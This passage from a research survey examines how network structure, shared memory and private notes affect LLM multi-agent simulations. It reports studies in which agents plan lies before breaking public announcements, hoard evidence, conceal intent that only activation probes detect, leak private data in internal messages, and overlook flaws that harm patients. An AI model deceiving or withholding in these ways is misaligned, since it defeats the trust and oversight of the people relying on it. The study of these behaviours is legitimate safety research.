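An agent can correct or mislead its neighbour through the same link. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The links ran in one direction, and each agent answered after reading the answers of the agents it listened to. The researchers began with a complete network and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

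To measure the spread of errors, they took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. To measure the spread of insights, they took 500 questions that the group had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. They scored each network with the formula

(1/N) ∑ fᵢ/√dᵢ

where N is the number of agents, fᵢ is how often changing agent i's answer flips the result, and dᵢ is that agent's number of links.

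Errors spread most in the complete network, and the chain's score for error spread was up to 19% lower. Insights spread least in the chain, and the complete network's score for insight spread was 10.5% higher. The differences in flipped answers must be larger than these differences in score, because the formula gives less weight to agents with many links. It multiplies each agent's effect by 0.45 in the complete network, but by 0.71 or 1 in the chain.

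Accuracy was highest when some, but not most, of the links were removed. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around agents that often make mistakes. This is sensible advice if the designer knows in advance which agents are accurate. Two existing methods that learn which links or agents to remove did no better in this analysis than random networks of moderate density.

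### Reaching agreement in groups of up to 100

Some tasks seem to need every possible link between agents, so a moderate number may not always be best. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, used tasks from AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents can message only their neighbours. They tested groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents, all running on the same model. The table shows success rates with 100 agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

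| Task | What the agents must do | Small-world | Scale-free | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Choose a different colour from every neighbour | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Matching | Pair up with a neighbour | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Vertex cover | Pick a small set of agents that touches every link | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Consensus | All settle on the same value | Failed | Failed | Failed |

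Only the complete network reached consensus consistently as groups grew, and it always took three rounds. It also used fewer tokens than some sparse networks. With 100 agents, it used about 2.6 million, compared with 10.7 million in the small-world network, which ran for 15 rounds. A small-world network of four agents also succeeded, but its three-round limit implies that all four were directly linked to one another.

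Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to sparse networks breaking up into clusters that cannot merge. However, they allowed 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter, which is enough for every fact to cross the network and come back. Agents in any connected network could have reached consensus within D rounds if each had adopted and passed on the value of the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of. Sparse networks made consensus harder, but the agents failed because they did not find or follow such a rule. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether a more capable one would have succeeded.

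The complete network, however, did worse than the scale-free network on matching, scoring 0.24 against 0.68 with 50 agents. This may be partly because agents in the complete network had 49 possible partners and only three rounds, while those in the scale-free network had 11 rounds. On a fifth task, choosing a single leader, the complete network succeeded only in very small groups, while Delaunay networks succeeded only in larger ones. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, so this odd pattern could be due to chance.

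### Why the best network depends on the task

The MMLU and AgentsNet results can both be true if the best network depends on the task. In the MMLU experiment, every agent could read the whole question, and the group needed one final answer. An agent that missed a message lost only another agent's opinion, which might have been wrong. Removing some links therefore did little harm and protected agents from one another's mistakes.

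In consensus tasks, by contrast, any value will do as long as every agent chooses it, so there are no wrong values to spread, but a single agent that misses the decision makes the whole group fail. In hidden-profile tasks, each agent holds some of the evidence, so the network has to get the facts to whoever decides while limiting the spread of false reports along the same links.

In the colouring task, agents need to hear only from their neighbours. Extra links can make the task harder, because any two linked agents must have different colours. In a complete network, every agent would need its own colour. Changing the network in AgentsNet can therefore change the problem as well as the flow of information, so it is hard to compare networks on the local tasks.

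### Shared documents and boards

Limiting who can message whom has little effect if all the agents can read the same document. Suppose five agents form a chain, and A, at one end, writes a fact in a shared file. E, at the other end, can read it in the next round, although a message would take four rounds to arrive. If everyone checks the file, the chain works like a complete network. For this reason, Orogat and colleagues kept shared state out of their experiment. They point out that a star network can also let every agent see everything if the hub keeps a common record.

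The record of past moves can have the same effect. El Mir and colleagues mention filtering the stag hunt's game history only for the unannounced conditions. If the announced conditions kept the full history, agents could read the hidden words one round late, along with everyone's moves. The whole group would then have seen each betrayal, which is another possible reason why cooperation collapsed in those conditions.

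But a message on a board is useful only if agents read it and act on it. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a shared message pool as a distinct type of network. In one of their examples, agents are building a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asks for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester can see this request but adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them.

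Across 851 records of multi-agent runs, Liu and colleagues found that different networks typically failed in different ways. Pipelines, in which each stage hands its work to the next, tended to lose information. With message pools, agents more often departed from the specification or contradicted earlier work. Liu and colleagues attribute this to later agents reinterpreting what earlier ones meant. Because the differences between networks could instead come from the software or the tasks, they built another 408 runs on one common program, and report the same general pattern.

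Shared records can also protect a group from lies. In a follow-up to their misinformation experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a read-only record of the victim's true availability. The adversaries kept lying, but an agent believed them in none of 40 cases, down from 8 of 40. A shared record that the adversaries could edit would not offer the same protection.

### Adding a group chat to a team

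Letting everyone talk to everyone is a natural remedy for poor coordination in workplace teams, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes teams of AI agents safer in *Aligning AI Teams*. They built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reported that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model.

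The standard team in the new study was a star network, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who had no direct contact with one another. All nine agents could read all the project's files and run programs on them.

In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but these goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost is at least $1,445.

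Srinivasan and colleagues used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score. With Claude Mythos Preview, a team of agents scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order of the models was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

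The researchers then gave all nine agents a group chat. This helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but teams still did not reliably match a single agent on either task. Having agents review one another's work was no more dependable, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The table shows the average effects on the sepsis task across models, compared with the standard team.

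| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, percentage points | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

For the last column, a language model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in the standard team did these things less often than a single agent. Those that did notice a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away, or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency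 when others are present.

A chat might not be enough because it gave the coders a place to report problems without making any of them responsible for looking for problems. They could already run the whole program and see its results, but each had been assigned only one part of it. The safety lead was responsible for looking for problems and had permission to change any file. The document seems to have worked differently, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

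The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the safety lead helped. The researchers assigned a lead to some teams and not others, but they did not assign agents to test or fix the program, so some other difference between runs could have affected both the testing and the final score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

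## Memory and private notes

Channels and networks determine which messages reach an agent, but the agent can use a message later only if the environment puts it into a later prompt. Simulations do this with four kinds of memory:

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Who can read it | What it does for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the current episode | Everything the agent has been shown and has openly done in this game | That agent; everyone can read the public part | Preserves past observations and visible moves |
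| Private notes | Text the agent writes for itself | Only that agent | Preserve choices and plans that appear nowhere else |
| Memory across episodes | Selected material from earlier games | Usually only that agent | Turns a series of games into one long game |
| Shared store | Entries from several agents | Agents with permission to read them | Can supply facts that the agent never saw |

In game theory, a player with perfect recall never forgets what it has seen or done. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines this using information sets, groups of positions that a player can't tell apart. A player has perfect recall if, for any two positions in the same information set, it saw and did the same things on the way to both. An agent whose prompt contains its whole local view meets this condition.

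### Cutting or summarising a transcript

Suppose that in a longer version of the spy game, A first tells C "B is loyal" and later tells C "B is the spy". With the full transcript, C can see that A has contradicted itself. If the environment keeps only the latest message, C's prompt is the same as in a game where A accused B from the start, so C must respond the same way in both games. A can now contradict itself without penalty, which may change its best strategy even though the voting rule and the scores are the same.

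A summary has the same effect if it leaves out the contradiction. "A suspects B" hides the difference between the two histories, while "A has changed its mind about B" preserves it. If C writes the summary, C decides what information its later calls receive, and may get the facts wrong. In the Among Us benchmark described earlier, agents with free-form notes often invented parts of their own history. If the environment writes one summary and shows it to every agent, that summary is a new public observation.

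Forgetting can even make a player more trustworthy. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice decides whether to use an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If she walks away, the made-up scores are 1 for Alice and 0 for Bobble. If Bobble cheats in the trial, the game ends and it gets 0. If it behaves in the trial but cheats afterwards, it gets 6 and Alice gets 0. If it behaves both times, it gets 4 and Alice gets 5.

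If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, it must cheat with the same probability x each time. Its expected score is

(1 − x)(4(1 − x) + 6x) = 4 − 2x − 2x²

which is highest when x is 0. Bobble therefore behaves, and Alice can trust it. If Bobble remembers the trial, it does better by behaving there and cheating afterwards. Alice expects this and walks away, so both end up worse off. A researcher who cut Bobble's transcript and saw it behave might wrongly credit the model with honesty.

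Berker and colleagues measure the value of memory by giving back only what the player once knew. In one single-player game, this raises the best expected score from 2/3 to 3/2. Also showing the player the results of chance events raises it to 2, but the extra gain comes from new information. Designers sometimes want an agent to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), for instance, mentions using forgetting to protect sensitive data.

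### Hangman with nowhere to write

In hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the host is a language model whose prompt contains only the public conversation. It announces that it has chosen a word but has nowhere private to write it down. After two guesses, the board shows `_A_E`, which fits both "lake" and "game".

The player now guesses L. A host that had chosen "lake" should fill in the first letter, and one that had chosen "game" should say there is no L. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of giving each answer is also the same, and it can't always be right.

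According to a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), an agent that sees only the public conversation can't both keep the transcript from revealing the secret word and always give answers that fit one fixed word.

This claim is slightly too strong as stated. A host that always uses "lake" needs no memory and meets both conditions. So does a host that derives the word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule, because it can repeat the calculation every turn. The proof rules out a free choice, in which either word would fit the same conversation. A host that follows a fixed rule can keep its word secret only from players who can't work out the rule.

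Without such a rule, the host has no secret word mid-game. Many words fit the board, and the model picks one only when someone asks for it. Choosing the word was meant to be one of the host's own moves, so losing that choice is a failure of perfect recall even if the prompt contains every public message.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying a conversation into several branches after four turns. In one branch, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, all of which fitted the board, and one was the revealed word. The agent passed if it confirmed that word, denied the rest, and had not given the word away earlier. An agent that answered by tossing a coin would pass about 3% of the time.

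The hangman test was run 50 times per setting. In a second task, the agent plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. The table shows pass rates for hangman, then for the patient task.

| What the agent keeps | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% / 2% | 12% / 26% | 4% / 12% | 12% / 14% |
| Best of four retrieval systems | 6% / 4% | 14% / 50% | 6% / 20% | 8% / 28% |
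| All its earlier reasoning | 94% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 94% / 16% | 98% / 82% |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76% / 70% | 98% / 96% | 92% / 18% | 100% / 56% |

Retrieval systems store the conversation and look up relevant parts of it. They helped little in hangman because the secret word was never in the conversation. A private note solved the problem for most models, usually in under 100 tokens. Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much space. Even with a note, Qwen3 32B failed the patient task, where it tended to reveal the illness.

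Agents also did worse if they could choose when to update the note. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of its hangman tests this way, compared with 92% when the program made it rewrite the note every turn.

In Werewolf or Avalon, the environment can print an agent's hidden role in every prompt. But a plan the agent doesn't write down is usually lost, because standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning after each turn. If an agent without notes cooperates for four rounds and betrays its partner in the fifth, it can't be carrying out an earlier decision that its later prompts omit. It may have worked out the same plan again each round, or decided to betray its partner only in the fifth.

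### Plan, announce, act

Researchers can make an agent write its plan down before it speaks. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used a protocol with three stages in each round:

1. **Plan.** Each agent privately writes which action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. **Announce.** The agents publicly announce their actions in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier announcements.
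3. **Act.** Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its actual action.

The environment copies each agent's plan into that agent's prompts for the second and third stages. After the round, the agents see all the announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent then rates its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5 and adds a short comment. These ratings and comments go into that agent's next planning prompt.

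An agent breaks its announcement if it acts differently from what it announced. The premeditation rate is

(broken announcements that also differed from the plan) / (all broken announcements)

For example, if an agent breaks 50 announcements and had planned an action other than the announced one in 48 of them, the rate is 96%. The paper's text also requires the final action to match the plan, but the formula omits this condition. An agent that plans to contribute 0, announces 5 and contributes 2 would count under the formula but not under the text. The two definitions agree when there are only two possible actions.

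Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 trials per condition. In the Diner's Dilemma, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and the group splits the bill equally. An agent always benefits from ordering the expensive meal, but everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. In El Farol, going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half of the agents go.

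| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agents had privately planned to break over 90% of them. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one agent accepts a lower payoff. In that game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of the announcements it broke.

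A planned falsehood was not always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one almost every time. They earned 2.99 points each, nearly the most the whole group could get.

The private ratings had a large effect in at least one case. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% of them in the second. In the published prompts, the ratings and comments are the only material from earlier rounds that reaches the planning stage, so they must have caused the change.

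But the notes did not protect an agent from exploitation. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, compared with 2.62 for the others, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, the Llama agent ordered it and they ordered the expensive one. When Claude and GPT agents played together, both soon began to announce honestly that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, although their payoffs stayed at 2. The ratings therefore reflected whether agents did what they announced, even when they announced a selfish choice.

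### Does the protocol create the plans?

The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two can differ. It also instructs the agent to maximise its outcome. The environment shows the agent its plan again before it acts, and a model that tends to be consistent may simply follow it. The protocol can therefore produce some of the premeditation it measures. Hiding the plan from half of the agents at the last stage would give a useful comparison.

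Four of the five researchers tested a less structured setting. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a paper on "strategic silence", Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources for a settlement. The agents had goals written as stories and could send free-form messages. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy.

| Goals in the group | Deceptive messages | Premeditated rounds for each impulsive one |
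|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 0.24 |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 4.01 |
| Mixed | 19.31% | – |

Agents with aligned goals deceived most often, but only about 19% of their rounds with deception were premeditated, compared with 80% for competitive agents. Premeditated deception therefore also occurs without the earlier protocol, but results from that protocol are a poor guide to how common it is when agents have other goals and can choose whether to speak.

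Competitive agents sent fewer messages and hoarded resources, so a deception rate per message makes their conduct look better than it was. Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold something. In the plan, announce, act protocol, every agent must make an announcement, so an agent can't mislead the others by staying silent.

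Agents also made up more claims as the game went on, by a factor of two to seven. Shi and colleagues link this to the settlement running out of resources. Agents also have a longer history to track in later rounds, which could increase honest errors.

### Reading intentions from private text

Some researchers look for intent in the reasoning a model writes while it chooses. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, a language model rated 20,428 broken announcements by how aware the agent seemed of breaking them. The scale runs from 1, where the agent never mentions the announcement in its reasoning, to 5, where it notes, for example, that nobody can observe the choice.

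This method fails if the model leaves its intention out of the text. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) report such a case in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, where they told some Gemma-3-12B agents to deceive their partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. The environment reversed each agent's choice 10% of the time, so a few of the betrayals were accidents.

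The researchers tried to separate planned betrayals from accidents with two classifiers. The one based on the words in the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance, while the one based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, separated them perfectly.

This is limited evidence of a hidden plan. The researchers recorded the activations just as the agent was declaring its choice, so the classifier may have detected only the word the model was about to write. The test also included just 25 accidents, and the text classifier looked only at single words and pairs of words, so a careful reader might have found more. Still, if an agent's private note contains no plan to deceive, that is poor evidence that the agent had none.

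### Notes to a future self

A private note can also help an agent carry a plan through several turns. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studied this in a prediction market, where agents trade shares that pay out if the answer to a question is yes. Three agents took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. Each had part of the evidence, and their combined evidence was enough to determine the answer.

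With every trade, an agent wrote a private comment that only its own later calls could read. In half of the market designs, it also wrote a public comment for its rivals. Galanis compared the two in three ways:

- **Similarity** measures how far the private and public comments use the same words, from 0 to 1.
- **The word gap** is the length of the private comment minus the length of the public one. Galanis treats a larger gap as hoarding.
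- **Deception** is a judgment by Gemini 3 Flash of whether the public comment reveals the agent's private evidence, withholds it or states the opposite.

Private comments averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40, and private comments were longer on average in 99% of markets. This difference in length does not show that agents hoarded information in nearly every market, because an agent could write 80 words explaining its trade in private and then truthfully reveal its evidence in five public words. The judge's ratings are a better measure of hoarding because they depend on what the public comment reveals.

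Agents revealed their evidence more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9. They could have left themselves instructions in their private comments, but their behaviour shows no sign that they planned when to reveal evidence. An agent loses nothing by telling the truth after its last trade, so planning could lead each agent to reveal more at its last turn. However, the increase also appeared in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the agent speaking still had another trade to make, and the other two agents showed little or no increase at their own last turns. Telling agents to maximise their profit over all rounds did not clearly change how they communicated.

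In a second set of markets, Galanis told the agents what had happened in the first 1,772. The word gap grew by about 15 words, and the odds of a more deceptive rating rose about 2.4-fold. Accuracy and profits did not improve. The agents had read that public comments made no difference to accuracy in the first set, so they may have seen little point in sharing their evidence. The second set used the same model versions but ran after the first, without random assignment.

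### Reputation over repeated games of Avalon

Memory across episodes lets an agent respond to what another agent did in an earlier one. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, most of them with memory of earlier games. The agents kept their names throughout, while the program assigned new roles for each game.

At the end of each game, the environment revealed everyone's role. Each agent then wrote two or three sentences about its own performance and a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, each agent's prompt included its last three self-assessments and all its past observations about each player, but not the old transcripts. The notes could state that Bob, for example, had been evil, so a player's reputation could reflect its past roles as well as its conduct.

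In a series of 50 games with the same five agents, agents described Bob as "straightforward" in their notes 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. Ellawela takes this as evidence that agents learn how a player's behaviour differs between roles. But the agents already knew the roles when they wrote the notes, so they may have chosen words to fit the roles. Collecting the descriptions before the roles are revealed would be a better test.

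The agents used their memories in play. Ellawela found 105 references to past games in the discussions. In some of these, agents cited a player's earlier role as a reason not to trust that player. The two players praised most in the notes by game 20 then joined 46% more approved teams than the two praised least. Reputation could explain this, but so could luck in the roles they were later assigned or a habit of picking certain names. Comparing how often the same names joined teams in games without memory would help separate these causes.

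In two matched sets of 60 games each, evil won 40 games with memory and 48 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, especially because games in a series with memory are not independent.

Another 18 games, all with memory, varied how long the model reasoned. Evil players let early quests succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of the 12 games with medium or high reasoning, but in none of the 6 with low reasoning. In other five-player games with low reasoning, they did so 36% of the time. Longer reasoning may make evil players more likely to delay sabotage, but six games per setting is very few.

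The environment can also keep the record, as it does with the reputation memory in the sustainability game described earlier. Such a record can't contain an agent's mistaken impressions, but it may not show why a player broke a promise.

### Leaks through shared memory and internal messages

A memory store that every agent can read exposes every entry to all of them, including agents that join later. The designer therefore has to decide who may add entries and who may read or change each one.

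El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested how much private data spreads in this way. In their 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, a coordinator assigns tasks to other agents. Each scenario has a set of private fields, only some of which the task requires. An agent that books appointments, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A leak occurs when a field that the task does not require appears in a channel.

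The benchmark can monitor seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and saved files. The main experiment covered three of them. The researchers looked for leaks by searching for distinctive planted strings, extracting known types of data, and using a language model as a judge. The table shows results from 4,979 runs with five models.

| Where private data leaked | Share of runs |
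|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, team | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, team | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents, team | 68.8% |
| Any of the three team channels | 68.9% |

Teams of agents leaked less private information in their final answers than single agents did, but much more in the steps before that. In one healthcare workflow, an agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing private.

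According to the abstract, checking only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations. But 41.7% is the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, so it is a share of all runs, not of violations. Among the team runs with a leak, about 61% had no leak in the final output.

These rates measure unnecessary exposure rather than harm, so a message can count as a leak even if only another agent in the same organisation reads it. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late 2026, but part of the problem lies in the software around them. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that any step in AutoGPT, a program for running agents, could read any stored data, and that every agent in MetaGPT, which simulates a software company, could see every role's messages.

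The environment can enforce privacy by checking whether an agent has the right to read a memory entry before copying that entry into the agent's prompt. This is more reliable than telling agents to respect privacy, because an agent can ignore the instruction. Private notes need the same check. If the agents in the Diner's Dilemma kept their plans in a store that everyone could read, each could see which meal the others really meant to order before making its own announcement.

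## What a result from a restricted-view simulation can show

Suppose researchers add a private channel between A and C to the spy game, and the share of games in which A deceives another agent rises from 30% to 45%. They conclude that hiding messages from outsiders makes such agents deceive. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The environment enforced the restriction, so B never saw the private messages.
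2. Nothing else changed between the two sets of games.
3. The measure counted deception and not something else, such as honest mistakes.
4. The agents would behave in a similar way outside the simulation.

### Checking for leaks

A designer can test for leaks by putting a random marker string, such as "K7Q-41XV", next to the line that tells A it is the spy, then searching for the string in every prompt that goes to B or C. If the string appears there because A wrote it in a public message, the environment worked as intended. If it appears before A has written it anywhere, the program leaked it.

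A random string is better than an ordinary fact for detecting leaks of private information because a model can't guess it or remember it from training. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a security benchmark, plants a marker in data that the agent has no permission to read and leaves it out of a matched control run. An answer that contains the marker then points to an access error.

A search for leaked private information has to cover every route into an agent's prompt. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same seven channels as AgentLeak and notes that only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient. Logs and files can expose private information without showing who received it, so the safest approach is to search the finished prompts.

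Markers catch only exact copies, so they would miss a summary that leaks the role by saying "A seems hostile". A stricter check uses a separate program to list the events each agent should have seen and compares that list with the agent's prompt. This also catches messages that the environment failed to deliver. In the spy game, the designer could also run the same fixed sequence of messages twice, with the roles of A and C swapped in the second run. B's prompts should be identical in both runs, so any difference is a leak, however it is worded.

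Gao and colleagues included checks of this kind among the 1,138 automated tests of their Werewolf program. They also report zero leaks in 11,724 decisions, but that figure covers the agents' output text, which a filter checked for secret roles and private reasoning before the text entered the game.

Even without a leak, an agent may work out what the environment hides. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office in which personal agents divide up work for their employees. Alice and Carol must take different tasks, one of which means working with Bob. Each has privately told a colleague that she avoids Bob because of repeated harassment, but neither has told the other. In 62 of 82 runs with a strict confidentiality instruction, one woman's agent considered whether the other woman was avoiding Bob too. A leak test shows only what text an agent received, so it can't establish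 that the agent stayed ignorant of the hidden information.

### Four versions of the same game

Adding a private channel gives A and C more messages, hides those messages from B, and usually also hides the channel's existence. Four versions of the game (arms) can separate these effects. The deception rates below are made up.

| Arm | Extra messages for A and C | What B can see | Games with deception |
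|---|---|---|---|
| No extra channel | None | – | 30% |
| Public channel | Ten | All ten messages | 35% |
| Secret channel | Ten | Nothing, and B doesn't know the channel exists | 45% |
| Disclosed channel | Ten | Only that the channel exists | 38% |

Each effect is a difference between two arms:

- **Capacity:** the public channel minus no channel, or 5 points.
- **Secrecy:** the secret channel minus the public channel, or 10 points.
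- **Disclosure:** the disclosed channel minus the secret channel, or −7 points.

Of the 10 points for secrecy, hiding the content accounts for 3 (38 − 35) and hiding the channel's existence accounts for the other 7. Researchers who ran only the first and third arms would find a 15-point rise and might attribute all of it to secrecy. Colosseum's main test of a secret channel has this gap, as Nakamura and colleagues concede.

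In the fourth arm, the environment should announce the channel to all three agents. If it tells only B, A still believes that the channel is secret, and the comparison measures only how B reacts.

Other details of a simulation can change along with the channel. In the stag hunt described earlier, the wording of the prompts changed along with the notice about hidden messages. Speaking order can also affect the results. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which agents playing Mafia could speak simultaneously, take turns or stay silent. Simultaneous messages helped them identify the hidden adversaries in all nine groups of 8 to 46 players, but taking turns removed most of the benefit. A private channel that runs before the public discussion could therefore affect the results through its timing alone.

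The baseline also needs careful design. Gao and colleagues removed the summaries of likely roles from the agents' prompts but kept the parts written around them. These agents may have done worse partly because their prompts were built for information they no longer had. Gao and colleagues leave a comparison with a prompt designed from the start to work without the summaries to future work.

The load on the model's servers can also affect the result, because failed calls can hurt one team more than the other. If the witch's call fails, she may lose her turn, whereas if one werewolf's call fails, another can still choose the victim. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated one condition with 32 simultaneous calls instead of 4. No calls failed at either setting. The good side won 30% of 100 games with 32 calls and 39% of 200 games with 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

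Taraz and colleagues varied almost only the sentence about confidentiality in the agents' system prompts, keeping the office, the employees' instructions and the random seeds the same. Across seven models, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% with no such sentence to 29% with an ordinary one and 1% with a strict one. Asking agents to keep a secret also made deception more common, although no prompt asked them to deceive. The share that gave false or misleading reasons was about 59% with no confidentiality sentence, 76% with the ordinary one and 69% with the strict one.

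### How many games a study needs

A standard approximation for the number of games per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deception rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For a rise from 30% to 45%,

n = 7.84 · (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 160

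Four arms of 160 games each, or 640 games in total, are enough to detect only the full 15-point effect. Detecting the 10-point effect of secrecy takes about 370 games per arm, and detecting the 5-point effect of capacity takes about 1,370. A study can therefore be large enough to detect the effect of a secret channel but much too small to show how much of it comes from secrecy and how much from capacity.

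Sample size should be counted in games rather than messages, because messages in the same game respond to one another and depend on the same roles, and one lie often requires several more to support it. If each game has m messages and the correlation between them is r, the effective number of independent messages is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 messages per game and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 160 messages from eight games are equivalent to only about 24 independent ones.

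Agents in the same game are not independent. Taraz and colleagues report results for 140 agents from 70 runs, but treat the counts as descriptive because the two agents in each run influenced each other. If agents remember earlier games, the independent unit is the whole series of games.

Researchers sometimes hope to save games by using the same random seed in both arms. Gao and colleagues did this in the 200 pairs of games described earlier and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the winner changed. With 58 changes in one direction and 21 in the other, the test statistic is

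(58 − 21 − 1)² / (58 + 21) = 16.4

which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The shared seeds removed little of the randomness, however. The winner differed in 39.5% of pairs, and with these win rates it would have differed in about 43.5% if the games had been unrelated. The model's randomly sampled messages probably sent the paired games in different directions early on.

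### What the judge can see

Many studies use a language model to label deception. A judge often has the complete transcript and everyone's secrets, which no player has. Whether this is appropriate depends on the question:

| Question | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Did A say something it had reason to think false? | A's local view up to that message |
| Could A's message have misled C? | C's local view |
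| Did a secret reach an agent that should not have it? | The full record, with the recipients of every message |

SOTOPIA-TOM gave its judge the full record because the judge had to trace who shared which fact with whom. In the spy game, a judge that knows A is the spy may find an ordinary remark by A suspicious. Researchers could test for this by giving the judge the same transcript with the roles hidden or swapped.

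Taraz and colleagues used two judges. The first saw what the agent had read and written, but not its reasoning, and could label a claim false only if something the agent had already read contradicted it. The second read the agent's reasoning up to the message in question and checked whether the agent had recognised the problem. Of 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged beforehand that the claim was false, and 18 of those then found reasons to dismiss the doubt. The other 21 had read the contradicting fact but never mentioned the conflict, so the evidence of intent is weaker for them.

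A separate judge looked for indirect hints about Bob and decided whether someone who read only the posted messages would understand them. But this judge had the secret in its prompt, so it may have overestimated how easily others could guess it. Taraz and colleagues left the indirect hints out of their disclosure rates.

Measurement can also change the agents' behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking agents to rate their own honesty may have this effect. Asking for private plans may also produce some of the planning that researchers then report.

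### Agreement with human raters

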